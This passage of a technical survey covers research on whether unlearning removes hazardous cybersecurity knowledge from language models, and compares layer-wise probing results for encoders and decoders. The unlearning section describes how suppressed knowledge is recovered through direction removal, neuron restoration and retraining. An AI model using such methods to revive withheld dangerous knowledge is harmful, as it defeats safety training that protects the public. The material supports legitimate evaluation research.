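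Neither kind of test examines the model's internals. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) objects that standard evaluations check only the text a model produces, not whether the new fact has replaced the old one internally. A model could answer "Paris" while its weights still contained everything needed to answer "Seattle".

### Unlearning and hidden knowledge

Unlearning raises this problem directly, because it aims to remove information without replacing it. Developers train a model further so that it stops answering questions about a dangerous subject, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. If the model stops answering, the training may have removed the knowledge or only prevented the model from expressing it.

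Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget material related to WMDP-cyber, a multiple-choice test on cybersecurity. In November 2026 they reported that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A Chinese press account, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the details. Some models scored close to 25 percent when choosing among A, B, C and D, which is no better than guessing. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. Of 23 models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

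This ranking alone is not conclusive, because the right answer may rank first only because it sounds most natural. The interventions are better evidence. Unlearning had shifted the internal states for cybersecurity questions in a common direction. When Shone and Dunlap removed that direction for two unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first rose from 32–47 percent to 72–84 percent. Removing a single shared direction can't supply hundreds of separate answers, so the answers must still have been in the model.

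In several other models, returning a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier behavior made some right answers rank first again. Some methods had hidden the answers by acting like a hidden trigger that disrupted the model's processing of text about cybersecurity. Others let the answer form in the intermediate layers but suppressed it near the output, by greatly strengthening neurons that are active on all kinds of text. The methods that looked most successful on the multiple-choice test used the trigger mechanism.

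新智元 also describes a 2024 study by Deeb and Roger that reached a similar conclusion without looking inside the models. They retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88 percent of its level before unlearning. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) described a controlled study in which different questions and strategic prompts recovered information that had appeared to be gone in standard tests. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) proposes a general conjecture that unlearning suppresses sensitive outputs but leaves the knowledge in the hidden states.

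*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports some contrary evidence. It used a readout of internal states to distinguish answers that a model conceals from answers it doesn't have. After unlearning with two common methods, RMU and NPO, the readout fell to its level for facts the model never knew. The paper therefore classes these methods as erasure. It uses the term to mean that no prompt, password or trigger brings the answer back, though it acknowledges that light retraining can recover some of the knowledge.

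The two findings conflict most clearly over NPO, which Shone and Dunlap classify as a method that suppresses an answer near the output. The models and questions differed, so both results could be correct. Like a probe, the readout may miss information that remains in a form it can't detect. The recovery experiments avoid that problem because they test whether the model can produce the answer again.

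## Studies that run the same test on encoders and decoders

Researchers have mostly used different experiments to study BERT than to study GPT and Llama. For example, they looked for facts in BERT with LAMA's fill-in-the-blank prompts and by identifying knowledge neurons, but in GPT-2 XL with causal tracing. Any difference in the findings could therefore come from the method, training text or model size as easily as from the causal mask. A few studies apply the same method to both encoders and decoders, though the models usually still differ in size and training data. These studies mostly concern words and sentences.

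### Which word it is, and in what form

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models, from BERT-base to Llama 3.1 8B, for a word's lexeme and inflection. The lexeme is the dictionary word it belongs to, so "walk" and "walked" have the same lexeme. The inflection is its grammatical form, which "walked" shares with "jumped". At each layer, they trained a ridge probe to predict each property from the state at the word's last token.

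The table gives the probe's percent accuracy on English text. DeBERTa is a later encoder about the size of BERT-large. Depth runs from the embeddings (0 percent) to the last layer (100 percent). The last column gives the lowest and highest accuracy for inflection across five depths.

| Model | Kind | Lexeme, 0% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Inflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Encoder | 89.6 | 73.7 | 58.5 | 53.1 | 93.8–97.8 |
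| DeBERTa-v3-large | Encoder | 91.4 | 67.3 | 48.2 | 30.9 | 93.9–98.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | Decoder | 90.6 | 73.7 | 69.0 | 60.9 | 91.5–97.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Decoder | 98.0 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 77.2 | 94.2–98.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Decoder | 94.4 | 69.4 | 79.2 | 72.8 | 93.6–97.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Decoder | 91.6 | 76.9 | 80.8 | 78.1 | 91.5–97.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Decoder | 86.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 | 91.2–97.6 |

Inflection stays readable at every depth in both encoders and decoders, while the lexeme becomes harder to read in deeper layers. Lexeme scores drop most in the encoders, but this may be due more to model size than to the attention mask. BERT-base and GPT-2 small both have 12 layers and a little over 100 million parameters, and their lexeme scores are nearly the same, at 66.5 and 67.1 percent halfway through the layers and 50.7 and 53.0 percent at the end. The larger decoders also have longer state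 vectors, which give a linear probe more dimensions to use.

In Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, the lexeme is harder to recover halfway through the layers than three-quarters of the way through. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* also reports that word-level features are hardest to recover across a wide range of middle layers.

A probe could predict lexemes just by recognizing word forms, so Li and Subramani added a control task like Hewitt and Liang's, which assigned random labels to "walk" and "walked" separately. Halfway through each model, the probe was more accurate on real lexemes than on random labels by 14.8 points in BERT-large and 14.6 points in Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the accuracy on lexemes therefore comes from recognizing word forms, and the small remainder is about the same in both models. For inflection, the differences were 52.0 points in BERT-large and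 48.2 points in Llama.

Li and Subramani acknowledge that the lexeme task is harder because it has far more possible answers, many of them rare. That could explain part of the contrast with inflection. They also tested five other languages, but without any encoder-only models, so the comparison between encoders and decoders covers only English.

"Echoes of BERT", an earlier version of the project, covered eight linguistic tasks. It found parts of speech and grammatical dependencies in early layers, semantic roles and named entities in middle layers, and coreference and relations in later ones. The order was the same in BERT, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2, and roughly matches what Tenney and colleagues had found in BERT. However, the final version, which Li and Subramani published in July 2026, covers only lexemes and inflection, so the order for semantics and entities has weaker support than the figures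 in the table.

### Human ratings of word meaning

Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, tested for meaning more directly. They trained ridge probes to predict 58 measures of English words from every layer of five encoders, including BERT-large, and five decoders, including Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-32B. Most of the measures come from human ratings or reaction times. They include how concrete and how pleasant a word is, how strongly it evokes a smell or a hand movement, and how early in life people learn it.

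In both encoders and decoders, word frequency was generally easiest to read in earlier layers, and concreteness, emotion and social meaning in later ones. Tikhomirova and Wulff calculated each measure's average depth in each model and correlated the resulting orders between models. When they averaged each word's states over 50 sentences, every pair of models correlated above 0.3, and some pairs of the same kind correlated above 0.7. The orders were most similar within each kind of model.

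The presentation of the word affected the results about as much as the choice of model. Words in a sentence gave better results than words alone for all 58 measures. One method put the word at the end of the question "What is the meaning of the word …?" This is a fair setting for a decoder because only the question mark comes after the word, so the causal mask hides almost no context.

Decoders and encoders differed more in the late layers. Measured by selectivity, defined here as the R² on real ratings minus the R² on shuffled ones, the best layer for a measure was in the last fifth of the layers in less than 1 percent of cases for decoders and 7.4 percent for encoders. Measured by R² alone, the shares were less than 1 percent for decoders and 29.7 percent for encoders.

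Plain R² seems a better guide than selectivity here. R² is negative when a probe's predictions are worse than always guessing the average, and on shuffled ratings it ranged from −0.58 to −0.01. Suppose one layer scores 0.40 on real ratings and −0.30 on shuffled ones, and another scores 0.45 and −0.05. Subtracting the shuffled score from the real one gives selectivities of 0.70 and 0.50. The first layer predicts real ratings less well but has the higher selectivity because its probe fits more noise.

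Measured by plain R², word meaning stays easy to read in the late layers of encoders much more often than in those of decoders. This agrees with the word-sense test by Liu, Kong and colleagues, and with their explanation that a decoder's higher layers increasingly represent the next word. But the largest encoder Tikhomirova and Wulff tested has 570 million parameters and the smallest decoder has 14 billion, so their results can't separate the effect of the attention mask from the effect of model size.

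### How similar two sentences are

The differences are larger for whole sentences. Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Investigating semantic subspaces of Transformer sentence embeddings through linear structural probing*, used pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. For each layer, they trained a matrix M to minimize the average of

(‖M·r₁ − M·r₂‖ − d)²

where r₁ and r₂ are the vectors for the two sentences and d is the rated difference in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1. The matrix projects the vectors down to a chosen number of dimensions, as few as two. If distances in that smaller space track human ratings on new pairs, the layer contains information about sentence meaning in a fairly simple form.

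Among the encoders, BERT-large reached a rank correlation of 0.71 with the human ratings, ELECTRA and the encoder half of T5 both reached 0.74, and RoBERTa reached 0.77. The decoders had lower correlations, with 0.57 for GPT-2 large, 0.58 for Llama 7B and 0.56 for OPT 30B. Size doesn't explain this gap, since OPT 30B has nearly 90 times as many parameters as BERT-large. Nikolaev and Padó found that models of the same family behaved similarly at very different sizes.

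The best layer varied among encoders and among decoders. BERT and RoBERTa did best near the top, but ELECTRA peaked at layers 8 to 10 of 24 and then declined. T5's encoder did poorly until its last layer, where the correlation jumped. In GPT-2 large, with a projection to 16 dimensions, the correlation started at 0.46, fell to about 0.28 in the middle layers and rose to 0.57 in the last. Llama 7B peaked at layer 11 of 32, dropped by almost half, and nearly recovered in the last layer. A model's training evidently affects which layer makes sentence meaning easiest to read, even among models with two-way attention.

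The size of the gap is less certain, because Nikolaev and Padó averaged the states of all tokens in the encoders but used only the last token's state in the decoders. The last token is often a period, and the model uses its state to predict how the next sentence starts. Averaging the decoders' states would also have affected the comparison, because a decoder's early tokens can't reflect the rest of the sentence. The experiment shows that encoders give better sentence vectors when researchers extract them in these common ways. It is weaker evidence that decoders represent less of what a sentence means.

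### Middle layers and compression

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of the encoder BERT-base, the decoder Pythia 410M, and Mamba 370M on 32 tasks. The tasks came from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, a standard collection that includes classifying, clustering and ranking texts. In all three models, some intermediate layer beat the last one on nearly every task, by 2 to 16 percent on average, and the best layer was often around the middle. The advantage of middle layers therefore does not distinguish encoders from decoders.

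The models did differ in how widely the states of a text's tokens were spread out. Skean and colleagues measured this spread with an entropy:

S = −Σ pᵢ · log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the states' total squared length that lies along direction i, with the directions chosen so that the first few account for as much of the total as possible. If four directions have a quarter each, S is log 4, or about 1.39. If one direction has 97 percent and the other three have 1 percent each, S is about 0.17. A low value means the states differ from one another in few ways.

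Skean and colleagues found that BERT's entropy stayed high in every layer, while Pythia's dipped sharply in the middle layers, especially in larger models. They suggest that BERT has less need to discard information because it has access to all the tokens at once, while a model that predicts the next token filters out details in its middle layers. They found some support for this in image models. AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image, had a similar dip in entropy and was most accurate in its middle layers. In four image models with other kinds of training, accuracy kept rising toward the last layer.

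Other results make it doubtful that next-token training alone causes the dip. Mamba also predicts the next token, yet its curve was flatter than Pythia's. Li and Subramani used a related measure, the number of directions needed to cover a fixed share of the variance. This number dropped sharply in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen 2.5 and Pythia. But Gemma, Llama and OLMo 2, which are also decoders, compressed gradually, as BERT and DeBERTa did.

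The collapse coincided with a few very large entries in the state vectors. The largest values were around 8,000 in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama 3. One very large entry can make a single direction dominate regardless of what the rest of the vector contains. Low entropy in these models may therefore reflect these few entries more than any filtering of meaning.

Skean and colleagues also compared Llama 3 8B with two versions that other researchers had retrained with two-way attention. Small changes to the text, such as swapped characters, altered the states less in both versions than in the original. Entropy rose in one version and fell in the other, so switching to two-way attention did not have a consistent effect on compression.

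More recent work complicates the advice to use middle layers. On the same benchmark, *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* reports that scores rose from the early to the middle layers, fell, and then recovered near the top. Most models peaked in one of the last few layers, though not always the very last. The drop and recovery resemble what Nikolaev and Padó saw in GPT-2 and Llama. The studies all indicate that the last layer is a poor default, but the best layer differs between them.

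### Encoders and decoders trained on the same text

In all of these comparisons, the encoders and decoders were also trained on different text. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) introduced the Ettin models, which pair an encoder with a decoder of the same size trained on the same data. The pairs range from 17 million to 1 billion parameters and provide the cleanest available comparison of the two kinds of training.

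The encoders did better at classifying and retrieving texts at every size, and the decoders did better on generative tasks. At 1 billion parameters, the encoder led 91.8 to 89.9 on classification and 43.4 to 41.7 on retrieval, while the decoder led 59.0 to 50.7 on generation. Even the 400-million-parameter encoder beat the 1-billion-parameter decoder on classification and retrieval, and the 400-million-parameter decoder beat the 1-billion-parameter encoder on generation.

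*Seq vs Seq* also continued training finished models with the opposite objective. Retraining the 1-billion-parameter decoder as an encoder raised its retrieval score from 41.7 to 43.2, almost level with the original encoder. Its classification score fell slightly, from 89.9 to 89.0, so retraining closed none of the gap on that task. At 400 million parameters, the retrained decoder closed about two-thirds of the retrieval gap and again lost a little on classification. Longer retraining might do better, but the original objective evidently has effects that don't disappear as soon as the model can attend in both directions.

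These scores measure whole models, so they don't show which layer holds a word's meaning or whether a state identifies a particular person. The Ettin pairs would be ideal for repeating the layer-by-layer experiments, since neither size nor training text could explain a difference between the encoder's and decoder's profiles.

### What the causal mask costs

In a text of n tokens, a decoder's state at position i can depend only on the first i tokens, an average of (n + 1)/2 across positions. In a ten-token sentence, the average is 5.5, compared with ten at every position in an encoder. This difference is largest near the beginning of the text and zero at the last token.

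Springer, Kotha and colleagues repeated the text so that words in the second copy could attend to words that come later in the text. In "The bank of the river. The bank of the river", the second "bank" can attend to the first "river". Repetition closed about three-fifths of the gap between Llama 2 and BERT-large on the word-sense test of Liu, Kong and colleagues.

Repeating the text might not close the whole gap between decoders and encoders, because the states in the first copy still reflect only the current and earlier words. In an encoder, once one layer has resolved the sense of "bank", the next layer can use that sense to interpret every other word. In the repeated text, only the words after the second "bank" can do so. The model's objective is also still to predict the next word, which repetition makes very easy. A state in the second copy may therefore represent the coming word at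 the expense of the current one, and Liu, Kong and colleagues saw signs of this in their repeated sentences.

Repetition also takes more compute. It doubles the number of tokens and roughly quadruples the number of attention scores, because the model compares each token with those before it.

The causal mask matters for names mainly when the identifying words come after the name, as in "Georgia elected a new governor". Sakata and colleagues repeated each sentence for this reason, which makes their results more comparable with those from encoders.

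### Word meaning, entities and facts compared

The matched studies barely test entity identity or facts. The table's rows on these topics compare results from separate experiments, so differences between the columns may come from the methods. The closest to a matched test for facts is Park and Jo's causal tracing of masked diffusion models, which have no causal mask.

| Information | Encoders | Decoders | Strength of the comparison |
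|---|---|---|---|
| Word identity | Early layers, fading toward the last | Early layers, fading less in larger models | Good: Li and Subramani used the same probes on both, though mostly the probes recognized word forms |
| General word meaning | Frequency earlier, concreteness and emotion later; often still clear near the top | Same order, but rarely clearest in the last fifth of the layers | Moderate: Tikhomirova and Wulff used the same probes, but the decoders were at least 24 times larger |
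| Word sense in a sentence | Near the top of BERT-large | About a third of the way up Llama 2 | Limited: Liu, Kong and colleagues ran the same test, but on only one decoder |
| Sentence meaning | Near the top in BERT and RoBERTa, lower in ELECTRA | Middle layers in some tests, last layers in others | Mixed: Nikolaev and Padó and Skean and colleagues disagree about the best layers |
| Entity identity | Coreference in BERT's higher layers; frozen BERT supports some entity linking | At the name's last token, with shared names separated by layer 8 of Llama 2 7B | Weak: no matched test in these studies |
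| Facts | Easiest to read in BERT's upper layers, where most of its knowledge neurons are | Recalled from the last subject token in early and middle layers, then passed to the final token | Weak: no matched test of an encoder in these studies; Park and Jo found the last-subject-token site in two-way diffusion models, but less sharply |
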